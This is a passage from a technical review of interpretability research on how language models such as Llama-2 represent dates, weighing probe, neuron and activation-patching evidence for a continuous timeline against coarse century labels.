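| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 | about 190 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 | about 90 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 | about 360 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 | about 630 |

For the three inner periods, the probe on Llama-2-7B has errors of 133, 108 and 97 years, close to its 101 years with random splits. But the period from 1386 to 1599 is a poor test, because the average date of the other names falls near it, so always guessing that average would do just as well. The most informative period is 1600 to 1814, where guessing the average would miss by about 360 years. The probe misses by 97, even though its training data included no names from that period.

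GloVe also does much better on this period than guessing the average date, with a median error of 183 years. Vocabulary changes gradually, so the words near a seventeenth-century name resemble those near names from the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and a probe can place the person between them. Success on an inner period missing from the training data is evidence against isolated century labels, but either word association or a shared timeline could explain it.

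The probe predicts poorly for the two end periods, whose dates fall outside the range of its training data. Its median error for people who died after 1814 is 337 years. An error of that size would place someone who died in 1918 at about 1580, well inside the training range. The news axis that Feuerstein and colleagues built failed in the same way.

Three differences explain why the two tests disagree:

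- Everyone in a missing century died within about 50 years of some training name. In Barenholtz's inner periods the distance can exceed 100 years, and in the earliest period it can exceed 2,000.
- Two of his five periods are at the ends of the list, against two of about thirty centuries.
- R² squares the errors, so the end periods dominate it. Judging by the median errors, they contribute about 90% of the squared error for Llama-2-7B. Proximity error is lenient towards large misses in antiquity, because few predictions fall there.

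Failure at the ends does not rule out a timeline either, because a linear probe could also fail there on a curved one. In the half circle of years from 1900 to 2000 described earlier, 1950 is at the top. A linear probe fitted only on 1900 to 1950 learns to read the year along a diagonal, up and to the right. After 1950 the curve turns downwards, and by 2000 the loss in height has cancelled the gain to the right. The probe therefore predicts 1949 for both 1950 and 2000, even though the years are in order along the curve.

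### Order within a century

To measure how well the probes order people who died in the same century, Barenholtz subtracted each century's average from the true dates and from the predictions, then correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.05 for GloVe. The entity vectors reached 0.14 on the people they cover. Within decades, no representation exceeded 0.03. Barenholtz takes this as evidence that none of them orders people meaningfully within a century.

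In a second test, he removed each person's century of death from the activations, using the same subtraction as for the static embeddings. This took out less than 4% of the variation in the activations, but a new probe fitted to the remainder had an R² of at most 0.01 for both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B.

A perfect timeline would also have produced that drop, so it is not strong evidence for century labels. Suppose the activation were the year of death. Isaac Newton died in 1727 and Francis Bacon in 1626. Subtracting the averages of their centuries, about 1750 and 1650, leaves −23 for Newton and −24 for Bacon, so the remainder no longer separates two people who died a century apart. Since the century accounts for 99.6% of the variance in year of death, no probe on the remainder can reach an R² above about 0.004, apart from chance variation in the test set.

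The order that remains after the subtraction is more informative, because the new probe can use any direction that sorts people within a century. If the activations contained a clean feature for decades or single years, the probe should find it. When Barenholtz removed the country codes for places in Llama-2-7B, the correlation for latitude within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55. For historical figures, the same procedure raised the correlation within centuries only from 0.12 to 0.13. This is evidence against a clean feature for decades or years at the last token of a name, at least in a model of this size.

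Barenholtz also removed what the static embeddings predict beyond the century. The correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03, while removing random directions that account for the same share of the variation left it at 0.13. So most of the weak order within centuries is also present in averaged word vectors.

A model may still be able to give exact dates when a probe recovers only coarse ones. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. When asked directly for the year of death, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly about 91% of the time. The study also fitted linear classifiers to the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me something about" a person in a given year, to detect whether the person was still alive that year. The classifiers were less accurate for years closer to the death, so they did not locate it precisely.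 These results fit attribute lookup, in which the model retrieves the date once a question calls for it.

### How much order a noisy timeline would show

Whether a correlation of 0.12 is too low for a timeline depends on how much noise the timeline contains. The probe's R² gives an estimate of that noise. None of the papers makes the calculation below.

Assume that the activation contains the true year of death plus a random error, and that the error is equally large in all periods and unrelated to the date. Call the spread of the true dates σ and the spread of the error n. The R² of the best linear probe is then σ² ÷ (σ² + n²), which rearranges to

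n² = σ²(1 − R²) ÷ R²

Within a single century, the true dates have a much smaller spread, s. If deaths are evenly spaced over the hundred years, s is about 29 years. The correlation between predicted and true dates within the century is

r = s ÷ √(s² + σ²(1 − R²)/R²)

For Llama-2-7B, σ is about 450 years and R² is 0.78, so n is 239 years. The formula gives r = 29 ÷ √(29² + 239²) = 0.12, the same as the observed value. Its values for the other representations are also close to the observed ones.

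| Representation | R² | Error in the readout, n | Calculated r | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 529 years | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 450 years | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 295 years | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 239 years | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With errors of more than two centuries, a probe can't be expected to sort people who died a few decades apart. A continuous but noisy scale would therefore show as little order within centuries as Barenholtz found.

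The real errors are not equally large, but assuming they are hardly changes the result. If the model's activations encoded the exact year for 78% of people and nothing about the year for the rest, the probe's R² would be 0.78 and the correlation within centuries would again be 0.12, because the large errors for the rest would outweigh the correct order among the 78%.

Another of Barenholtz's results fits the same calculation. When he replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the person's true century, the R² for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.78 to 0.94, which suggests that the differences between predictions within a century only add error. A noisy timeline would produce a similar rise. Least squares shrinks predictions towards the overall average, so the average prediction for a century lies about 78% of the way from the overall average to the truth. This leaves 0.22², or about 5%,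 of the variance unexplained, giving an R² of 0.95.

The agreement does not establish that the probe reads a timeline, because some century labels would produce similar agreement. A label for the century of death, with random errors, gives a correlation of zero. But the model may label people by the century in which they were active. Elizabeth I of England, for example, died in 1603, but most writing about her concerns the sixteenth century. If the label gives the century thirty years before a person's death, people who died early in a century mostly get an earlier label than those who died late in it. With the same 239 years of error, this label gives a correlation of about 0.15, too close to the calculated 0.12 for the test to distinguish it from a timeline.

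The calculation underestimates the errors at both ends of the list. Because of the shrinkage, a straight timeline with this much noise would also miss dates outside the training range, but by less than the probe does. For the period after 1814, the predicted median error is about 170 years and the observed error is 337. For the period before 1151, the predicted error is about 380 years and the observed error is 509. Both predictions use the same assumptions about the periods as the earlier table. The model's scale of years is therefore probably not one straight line from antiquity to the present. It may bend, or the probe may rely partly on features specific to a period, such as modern vocabulary, and it had no training names from these two periods.

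Noise has the same effect over shorter spans. Bai and colleagues fitted ridge probes to questions about US presidents' terms and the release dates of artworks. The probes ordered items well over long spans, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 for artworks in Llama 3.1 8B, but the correlation fell below 0.3 in windows of about five years. They conclude that the model encodes time in relative rather than exact terms. However, their typical error for artworks was 7.3 years, and with that much noise even a continuous scale would give a correlation of only about 0.2 within five years. The typical error for presidents' terms was 2.6 years, which would allow a correlation of about 0.5, so a value below 0.3 there would be better evidence of a coarser representation.

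### A mesh of coarse and fine dates

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture a "discretized hierarchical mesh" in which each item is a mixture of reference points at several levels of detail. Suppose one level has a point every 100 years and a finer level has one every 10. Newton's death in 1727 would be 73% of the point for 1700 and 27% of the point for 1800. On the finer level, it would be 30% of 1720 and 70% of 1730. A linear probe that uses the reference years as weights recovers 1727 from either level.

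Such a mesh consists of separate features, as century labels do, but its features are graded, so it can represent any year in between. It also explains why removing one century has little effect. People who died in the seventeenth century are represented as mixtures of the points for 1600 and 1700. A probe can learn the weight for 1600 from sixteenth-century names and the weight for 1700 from eighteenth-century names, without any seventeenth-century names. But when everyone who died after 1814 is removed, the points for 1900 and 2000 are almost unused, so the probe has no good weights for them.

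The result for 1600 to 1814 limits how the mesh's points could be spaced. The point for 1700 applies only to people who died between 1600 and 1800, and nearly all of them are missing from the training data. With century points alone, the median error would be about 180 years even without noise, but Llama-2-7B's is 97 years. The mesh would also need coarser points, several centuries apart, to cover the period missing from the training data.

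Experiments with years written in the prompt give direct evidence of features at several levels of detail. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, used transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward step with many units, only a few of which are active at a time. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that were active for all the years they tested, with descriptions such as "years starting with 20", and others that responded to a single year. The two kinds overlapped in layers 4 to 7, which suggests that the model computes coarse and fine information side by side.

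They also found features tied to events, such as one for the language of the coronavirus pandemic. They tested such features on people, places and events from particular years, and each was active for a period between 2015 and 2024 and inactive for unrelated items. This resembles the overlapping points of a mesh. But word association would also predict a pandemic feature, a website generated the feature descriptions automatically, and Llama 3.2 1B showed the pattern only weakly. A ten-year range also doesn't show how a model arranges centuries.

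Averaging the probe's predictions over everyone on the existing list who died in the same decade could better distinguish a timeline from century labels. The probe's error of 239 years for one person shrinks to about 13 for an average of 340 people, as long as each prediction comes from a probe that was not fitted on that person. The averages would climb steadily from decade to decade if the model has a timeline or a mesh, but with century labels they would stay flat for several decades and then jump by most of a century. Barenholtz divided the people by century but did not publish a curve by decade.

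The other experiment is to remove a window of dates centred on one year, such as 1750, and widen it from 50 years to 400. The centre year should be far from the average date in the list, so that a probe that has lost all its information would show a large error. With a straight timeline, the error should stay nearly flat at every width. With century labels, it should jump once the window covers a whole century. With a mesh, it should rise when the window covers a reference point and no coarser point spans the gap. A smooth rise that also appears with GloVe would point to vocabulary. Since vocabulary also changes smoothly over time, neither experiment can replace the test Barenholtz proposes on people whose vocabulary suggests the wrong period.

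## Testing whether one direction serves people, artworks and headlines

If the model represents years along a single direction, a song, a novel and a politician's death from the same year should have the same position along it. Alternatively, the model could have separate directions for songs, books and politicians, and the probe could add them together.

Gurnee and Tegmark note that a probe may sum separate directions for different kinds of entity. For example, a latitude probe could sum one direction for cities and a perpendicular one for natural landmarks. Four invented artworks illustrate how well such a sum can work. The first number in each activation varies only among songs, and the second only among books.

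| Artwork | Activation | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Song | (−10, 0) | 1970 |
| Song | (20, 0) | 2000 |
| Book | (0, −15) | 1965 |
| Book | (0, 15) | 1995 |

The model has two unrelated scales, but a probe with the weights 1 and 1 and the constant 1980 dates all four perfectly, so there appears to be one year direction, (1, 1). Leaving the books out of the fit reveals the separate scales. The second number never varies among songs, so ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, and the probe dates every book to 1980.

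Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate probe to each of their three dated lists and did not apply a probe from one list to another. In their abstract, they call the representations "unified across different entity types", but for dates their evidence covers only different kinds of item within the same list.

### Leaving out one kind of item

Within each list, Gurnee and Tegmark removed all items of one kind from the training data, fitted a probe on the rest and used it to date the removed items. They give books and films as examples of kinds. For historical figures and headlines, the kinds are probably occupations and news desks. The table gives the average proximity error with the kind in the training data, then without it.

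| List | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 0.164 → 0.168 | 0.153 → 0.159 | 0.149 → 0.149 |
| Artworks | 0.224 → 0.305 | 0.207 → 0.283 | 0.159 → 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.199 → 0.289 | 0.171 → 0.266 | 0.144 → 0.219 |
| Places worldwide | 0.120 → 0.151 | 0.117 → 0.147 | 0.113 → 0.147 |

The test never left out a kind that makes up most of its list. Most of the artworks are songs, so the test shows how well a probe trained mainly on songs dates books and films, but not how well a probe trained on books and films dates songs. This also partly explains why the normal error for artworks in Llama-2-70B is 0.159 here, compared with 0.105 in the test that removed decades.

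For historical figures, the error hardly changes. If the model had separate directions for politicians and painters, a probe fitted without painters would predict about the same year for every painter. That would give an error of about 0.38 if the dates were evenly spaced, as with a missing century. The small change in error is therefore good evidence that one direction serves people of different occupations.

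The probes do much worse on artworks. For Llama-2-70B, the error rises about halfway from its normal value to 0.38. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes "largely generalize across entity types", with artworks as the main exception. This describes Llama-2-70B fairly well, but in the two smaller models the error rises more for headlines than for artworks, so headlines are an exception too.

The gap remained in larger models. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B, the error for artworks fell by 0.065 when the training data included labelled artworks, but by only 0.034 when they were left out. About half of the larger model's improvement in dating books and films therefore depended on having labelled books and films in the training data.

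### The right order with the wrong dates

In a footnote on the artworks, Gurnee and Tegmark report that the Spearman correlation is still high for the kind of artwork left out of the probe's training. They attribute the larger error on that kind to a wrong offset, because the kinds are not spread evenly over time. When books are left out, for example, the probe puts them in roughly the right order but dates them all too early or too late by a similar amount.

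Suppose one number in the activation tracks the year, and this number is one higher for books than for songs from the same year. A probe fitted on songs predicts the year as 1990 plus ten times this number.

| Book's true year | Number in the activation | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | −2 | 1970 |
| 1975 | −0.5 | 1985 |
| 1990 | 1 | 2000 |

The predicted order is perfect, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But every book's predicted year is ten years too late, so R² is only 0.33. If the predictions for other artworks are spread evenly between 1950 and 2020, about 20/70 of them fall within ten years of a book's true date, giving a proximity error of 0.29. That is close to the 0.271 that Gurnee and Tegmark found.

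Real predictions also scatter. If dates are again assumed to be evenly spread, the usual error of 0.159 means an average miss of about five and a half years, and 0.271 means about nine and a half. Adding an offset of roughly nine years to the usual scatter would explain the whole increase. This estimate is not from the paper, which gives no value for the correlation or the offset.

The uneven spread of dates can produce an offset. If films on the list are on average ten years newer than songs, a probe fitted on both can use the kind of artwork as a shortcut, adding a few years to anything whose activation resembles a film's. The activations of books also fall somewhere on the scale that separates films from songs, so the probe adds or subtracts years for books too, even though the adjustment is unrelated to when they appeared.

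In that case the offset comes from the probe, and the model may still have a single timeline. But the offset could also be in the model, as in the table, where a song and a book from the same year have different values. The model would then have parallel timelines, and any part of the network that compared a song with a book along this direction would get the wrong answer.

To tell them apart, one could subtract from each activation the average for its kind before fitting the probe. This removes the shortcut, so the probe can learn only from differences among songs or among films. A few labelled books would then supply the missing constant. If the error for books fell back to about 0.16, one direction would serve them as well as it serves songs, and the size of the constant would show how far apart the two kinds lie along it. If the error stayed near 0.27, the probe would be ordering the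 books less accurately than the footnote suggests.

Even a high rank correlation would not settle which explanation is right. It would be evidence against completely separate scales, but a model could have a label for "the 1970s" that applies to both songs and books. Word association could also produce a shared direction, because a novel and an album from 1975 both appear near the vocabulary of the 1970s. The hidden variable in the theory of Karkada and colleagues would have the same effect. Barenholtz limits his claims to the probe results and excludes the findings across kinds of entity, so nobody has reported whether averaged word vectors pass the same test.

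### Testing across lists

A stronger test would apply a probe trained on one list to another list without changing it. The result would depend heavily on which list supplies the probe. In Llama-2-70B, the probe for historical figures has a typical error of about 180 years, while the artworks span only 70 years. By the calculation used earlier for order within a century, that probe would order the artworks with a correlation of only about 0.1, even if the model placed people and artworks on exactly the same timeline.

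The reverse test, applying the artwork probe to people, is more promising. The probe's typical error on artworks is about seven years. If it dated people as precisely, it could reach a correlation close to 0.9 on those who died between 1950 and 2000. The actual correlation would be lower, partly because many people die decades after the period they are known for, but even 0.5 would be easy to distinguish from zero. The headlines, from 2010 to 2020, overlap in date with the artworks but hardly at all with the historical figures, so the artworks are the natural list for linking the other two.

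*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares words for years with other words. It studies the dictionary directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from GPT-2 and finds one for historical dates. When features unrelated to dates are projected onto this direction, their positions relative to the year features show which period they belong to. This is the closest thing to a test of whether names and year words share a scale, and the result favours a shared scale. But word association should also align the features for a period's words with its years.

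A direction found on year words might also have less to do with time than it appears. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gave the open model OLMo2-7B prompts of the form "In 1850, there", with years from 1000 to 4000, and examined which tense the model used to continue them. The paper searched for a single direction along which swapping the values between two prompts would switch the tense. In early layers, the swap still worked more than 90% of the time when the replacement value came from a prompt where a four-digit number was not a date. The direction therefore responds to numbers that look like years, even when they aren't dates. If a probe fitted on year words failed to predict dates for names, this could be one reason. A probe fitted on names would need a similar control.

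Other studies find similar shapes, which is weaker evidence than a shared direction. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories about three people and a question about one of them. Some sentences contained a calendar date, a duration or a time of day, and others implied a year, as in "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope". For each kind of expression, they proposed several shapes, including a line, a semicircle, a circle and separate clusters. For each shape, they looked for the three-dimensional projection of the activations whose distances best matched it, and measured the mismatch on held-out sentences.

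Tiblias and colleagues found that calendar dates fitted a circle, while other expressions formed lines or clusters. The structure also changed when the same story ended in a different question. The circle doesn't count against a timeline of years, because a calendar date such as a birthday has no position in history. The changes between questions matter more, because a direction found on bare names may not be the one the model uses after a question. But the study fitted a separate projection for each set of sentences, so its results cannot show whether two sets with the same shape share directions.

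The same caution applies to comparisons across languages. An and colleagues compared English and Chinese by rotating the path through one language's eras onto the other's. Because there are only four eras per language and activations have thousands of dimensions, a rotation can always bring the two paths into the same small space. A good fit after rotation shows that the paths have a similar shape, but not that they share a direction. An and colleagues also added the English vectors to Chinese prompts without rotating them, which tests for a shared direction more directly. Both comparisons match stages in each language's history rather than calendar dates. Old English runs from 450 to 1150, while Old Chinese runs from the twelfth century BC to the third century AD.

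### Birth, career and death dates of the same people

Takagi and colleagues tested transfer between dates more directly, although their dates belong to the same people. They fitted separate PLS probes for birth year, death year and the year a person started working, each on 1,000 people. They then applied all three probes to 402 other people whose three dates were known. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, a probe fitted to any one of these dates predicted the other two well. The probe for the start of work even predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

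To find out which of these closely related dates a probe follows, Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities agree after removing what a third explains. If P is the probe's predictions, B the true birth years and W the true start of work, the partial correlation of P and B, holding W fixed, is

r(P, B | W) = (r(P, B) − r(P, W) × r(B, W)) ÷ √((1 − r(P, W)²) × (1 − r(B, W)²))

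Suppose the predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with birth year and 0.88 with the start of work, and the two true dates have a correlation of 0.98. The top of the fraction is 0.90 − 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.038 and the bottom is 0.095, so the partial correlation with birth year, holding the start of work fixed, is 0.40. The partial correlation with the start of work, holding birth year fixed, is −0.02. The predictions therefore follow birth year, although the raw correlations differ by only 0.02. The method can separate closely correlated dates, but small errors in the raw correlations also have large effects on the result.

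Takagi and colleagues calculated two partial correlations for each probe. The first, which they call fidelity, measures how well the probe's predictions agree with the date it was trained on, holding the other date fixed. The second, contamination, measures how well its predictions agree with the other date, holding its own date fixed, on activations from prompts that ask for the other date. The results across layers for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

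| Probe fitted to | Fidelity | Contamination by the other date |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | peaks above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
| Start of work | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |

The probes for birth year and for the start of work both mostly follow birth year. The start-of-work probe contains little information about when someone started working beyond what their birth year implies. In Qwen2.5 32B, the start-of-work probe also follows birth year, but less strongly, and the other two models show a similar pattern.

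A model that stored only birth years would show an extreme version of this. Most people start work at a similar age, so a probe trained to predict the start of work would use the birth-year direction, add about twenty years and predict fairly accurately. The probe would have almost no fidelity and a great deal of contamination. Takagi and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the models encode birth years more strongly than the start of work, and that the two are entangled. They connect this with earlier evidence that language models recall popular facts better. They suggest that the memory of a less common fact is mixed with that of a related one.

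Fidelity for the start of work may also be low because the recorded dates are less exact. A birth year is usually a single well-documented fact, but a musician's working life could start with a first concert, a first recording or a first job. Inexact dates would lower fidelity however the model represents the start of work. They would also help to explain why the probe fitted to the start of work did so well on birth years. If both probes find approximately the same direction, chance differences between their training samples could decide which one does better.

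Probes also seem to exaggerate what attributes have in common. Takagi and colleagues found that probes for the area, population and latitude of places predicted one another more strongly than the real correlations would justify. A PLS direction may capture something more general than the attribute, perhaps prominence or size. The same effect would be hard to notice in people's dates because they are so strongly correlated. Takagi and colleagues hypothesized that numerical attributes share a linear subspace, but acknowledge that they did not find a single subspace that works for arbitrary attributes.

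Transfer between a person's dates is therefore weak evidence for a shared timeline. All three dates depend on when the person was alive, so a label for their generation or the vocabulary of their period would also produce transfer. People who were born in the same year but died decades apart provide a better test. Franz Schubert and the German emperor Wilhelm I were both born in 1797, but Schubert died in 1828 and Wilhelm in 1888. A direction for year of death should place them about sixty years apart, while a direction for birth year should place them at the same point. One pair would tell us little because the probe makes errors, but the average over several hundred such pairs would show how much of the gap in lifespans the direction recovers. The released file of historical figures already has the dates this test needs.

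## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can read a date that the model never uses, because later layers may ignore much of what is in the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a probe's good predictions do not show that the model uses that information.

A made-up activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. Both numbers track the year of death, so ridge regression gives each a weight of 25, with a constant of 1900. The model's later layers don't use the first number. They multiply the second by 50 and add 1900. For someone who died in 1950, the activation is (1, 1).

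| Activation | Probe's date | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unchanged | 1950 | 1950 |
| (3, 1), only the first number raised | 2000 | 1950 |
| (2, 2), moved along the year direction | 2000 | 2000 |

Raising the first number moves the probe's date by fifty years but doesn't change the model's answer. Moving the activation along the year direction changes both the probe's date and the answer, although half of that direction has no effect on the model.

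Researchers change activations while the model runs and compare its output with and without the change. Pushing an activation along a direction tests whether the direction can control the answer, and removing information tests whether the model needs that information.

### Neurons that track the date

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons that act like the probe by finding those whose input or output weights are closest to the year direction. A neuron is one unit in a feed-forward step, and Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 of them. Each neuron uses its input weights to compute a weighted sum of the activation, and the result determines how much of its fixed list of output weights it adds to the residual stream. Both lists of weights are as long as an activation, so they can point in the same direction as a probe.

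Using these weights as a ready-made probe gave fairly good dates. Neuron 3610 in layer 19 (L19.3610) has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Squaring this gives 0.59, which can be roughly compared with the fitted probe's R² of 0.788. The paper treats such neurons as a lower bound on what the model represents, because a model usually spreads a feature over many neurons. It also stresses that the model learned these neurons only from next-token prediction. But the researchers still relied on labels to find them, because they chose a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands for their resemblance to a probe fitted to those labels.

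Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the neuron L19.3610 affects Llama-2-7B's output. They used prompts about a famous song, film and book, each of which named the work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token gives the decade. They fixed the neuron's activity at the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. As a control, they did the same with nine other neurons from layer 19. Adjusting just this one neuron, L19.3610, could change the predicted decade for all three works.

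This shows that the neuron can influence a date, but the test covers only three works and one neuron. The controls are the first nine neurons in the layer, most of which probably have nothing to do with numbers. Neurons that favour particular digits would be stricter controls, because L19.3610 might raise the probability of the digit 8 directly, without changing anything the rest of the network uses as a date. Testing it on questions answered in words, such as whether a song came out before or after the Beatles broke up, would help to rule this out.

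In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark set the activity of one neuron at a time to zero. They then searched a set of Wikipedia articles for the places where this most increased the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. When the loss rises by 1, that probability falls to about 37% of its former value.

| Neuron switched off | Text before the token | Next token | Rise in loss |
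|---|---|---|---|
| L18.9387 (time) | "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album" | He | 2.25 |
| L18.9387 (time) | "was released in February 1992 as the third single from the album" | What | 1.56 |
| L19.3610 (time) | "original 30 Carry On films (1958–19" | 7 | 0.91 |
| L20.7423 (space) | "caps for Portugal including participation in the 198" | 4 | 1.63 |

In the first row, the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth. That token is probably the start of *Hearts in Armor*, an album by the country singer Trisha Yearwood. The model may use the release date to predict which album comes next.

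The rest of the list makes this less certain. Of the ten passages where removing L18.9387 hurt the model's predictions most, seven contain a date between 1991 and 1993, and none of the ten missing tokens is part of a date. The neuron may therefore respond to pop and country music of the early 1990s instead of to time in general. For L19.3610, two of the ten missing tokens are digits of a date, as are two of the ten for L20.7423, which the paper presents as a neuron for space.

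Any neuron has ten passages that it affects most, and the paper does not report an average effect or a comparison with switching off random neurons. This experiment therefore adds little support to the paper's claim that the model uses these features. The pinning experiment supports the narrower claim that a neuron tracking release dates can change the decade the model gives for a famous work.

### Shifting a person's birth year

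Heinzerling and Inui intervened on many more names, using activation patching. Each component of their PLS fit to 1,000 popular people supplies a direction, and the experiment on birth years had four steps:

1. They took 100 other people and asked the model for each one's birth year, adding "One word answer only" to the question.
2. They shifted the activations along one component, in 80 steps. The steps ran from the lowest to the highest position that the training people occupied on that component.
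3. At each step, they recorded the year in the model's answer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the size of the shift and the year, so a model whose answers always rose with the shift would score 1.

They applied the shift in five neighbouring layers, centred 30% of the way through the network, and at up to four tokens around the end of the name. They used several layers because later layers can partly undo a change made in only one. They chose the layers and tokens by trying different options on birth years in Llama-2-7B, so birth years have a small advantage over the other properties they tested.

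Llama-2-13B answers 1902 for Karl Popper without any shift. The table gives its answers for shifts along two of the six components tested, with the largest shift in either direction scaled to 1.

| Shift | Component 1 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
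| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Component 5 moves the answer in the right order, with a correlation of 0.98, but its steps are uneven. The largest positive shift adds 110 years, while the largest negative one removes only 22. Component 1 makes the answer jump back to 1619 and then forward to 1815, yet its correlation is still 0.91. Component 6 has a correlation of only 0.39, so picking the best component for one person after seeing the results makes the control look more precise than it is.

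A high Spearman correlation does not show that the model's answers move gradually through the years. A model that gave only two answers, 1880 and 1930, and switched from one to the other halfway through the shifts would have a correlation of 0.87. A model that stepped through three answers, each for a third of the shifts, would have a correlation of 0.94. Across the 100 people, the average correlation for birth year in Llama-2-13B was 0.84, which a few era labels along the direction could produce.

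Even if a probe predicts a property well, shifting the activations along its direction may not control that property well. The table lists the best PLS scores for Llama-2-13B next to the average correlation between shift and answer.

| Property | R² of the PLS probe | Correlation of shift and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Height of a place above sea level | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
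| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The probe predicts elevation least accurately, but shifting the activations controls the model's elevation answers best. The low correlation for longitude could arise because longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, but that cannot explain the result for population, which does not wrap around. These results suggest that a direction can change the model's answer without holding the information that the probe uses.

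### A timeline or a sense of size

One explanation is that a shift makes the model answer with a larger or smaller number, whatever the number is about. Llama-2-13B gives the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. The first step along the population direction raises this to 10 million, and later steps give 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion appear because they are common in the training text as the populations of China and the Earth.

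To measure how specific the directions are, researchers shifted activations along the direction for one property and asked the model about another. In the smaller model, the effect on the other property, averaged over all pairs of properties, was nearly as large as the intended effect.

| Model | Average correlation for the intended property | Average correlation for other properties |
|---|---|---|
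| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that in Llama-2-7B different properties share directions for generic small and large values, which the model turns into a year, a height or a population depending on the question, and that Llama-2-13B also has more specific directions. Two models are too few to establish that model size explains the difference.

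Shifting a person's birth year also changed the model's answer for the death year, with a correlation of 0.68. This side effect is reasonable if the model has a timeline, because someone born in 1957 cannot have died in 1940. A generic direction for larger numbers would have the same effect, so the result fits both explanations.

Questions about people born before Christ would help distinguish a direction for later times from one for larger numbers, because BC dates run backwards. Plato was born in about 428 BC, so a shift towards later times should lower the number in the model's answer, while a shift towards larger numbers should raise it. Asking how many years ago someone was born would provide the same test for people born after Christ. Heinzerling and Inui did not include either test. They asked whether a shift worth 100 years would change an elevation by 100 metres or by some comparably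 large amount, such as 1,000 metres. The answer would help to describe a generic direction, if there is one.

### Asking who was born earlier

An advantage of asking the model to compare two people is that the answer is yes or no, so a push towards larger numbers cannot change it by itself. For the answer to change, the model has to use the shifted activation.

El-Shangiti and colleagues used questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added a multiple of the first PLS component to the activation only at the last token of the second name. They then compared the share of answers that changed with the share that changed after adding a random vector.

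In Llama 3 8B, the PLS direction changed clearly more answers than the random one for birth and death years. The gap was narrower for the latitude of places, but even without a shift the model got only 56% of latitude comparisons right, little better than guessing. The effect for birth years also appeared in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In all three models it was limited to roughly the first half of the layers. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, it peaked near layer 11 and was gone by layer 16. By then the model may already have passed the information from the name to later tokens, in which case shifting the name's activations would no longer affect the answer.

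El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts a date for each person and then compares the dates. Their measure is too weak to support this conclusion, because it counts every changed answer, including changes that contradict the new date. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987, so the model should answer yes when asked whether Ronaldo was born first. Shifting the model's representation of Messi's birth year to 1980 should change the answer to no, but shifting it to 2020 should not. The measure counts a "no" as a success in both cases.

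The random vector is also an easy control to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the directions along which activations vary most, so shifting along it disturbs the model little. A PLS component lies along a direction with a lot of variation, so shifting along it could change more answers just because it disturbs the model more. A fairer control would be an equally disruptive shift along a direction that separates painters from politicians. The authors acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the size of the shift, which they did not explore fully.

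Without any intervention, Llama 3 with its best prompt got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and Mistral got about a third wrong, even for people whose birth years the model had stated correctly. If a model compared two positions on one noisy timeline, most of its mistakes should involve people born a few years apart, and it should almost never get the order wrong for composers born in 1700 and 1900. Sorting the wrong answers by the gap between the birth years would test this without an intervention, but the study includes no analysis of the errors.

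### Intervening on years in the prompt

Interventions on written years have given clearer effects, partly because the date is already in the text. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested models on a task in which they read the year an event started and have to give a later year for its end. The study replaced the activation at the starting year with one from a prompt that differed only in the year. In mature models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this lowered the task score by 0.67 to 0.74, a large effect. After only 1,000 training steps, the same replacement raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32. The models' use of the year therefore reversed during training, which a probe's R² would not show.

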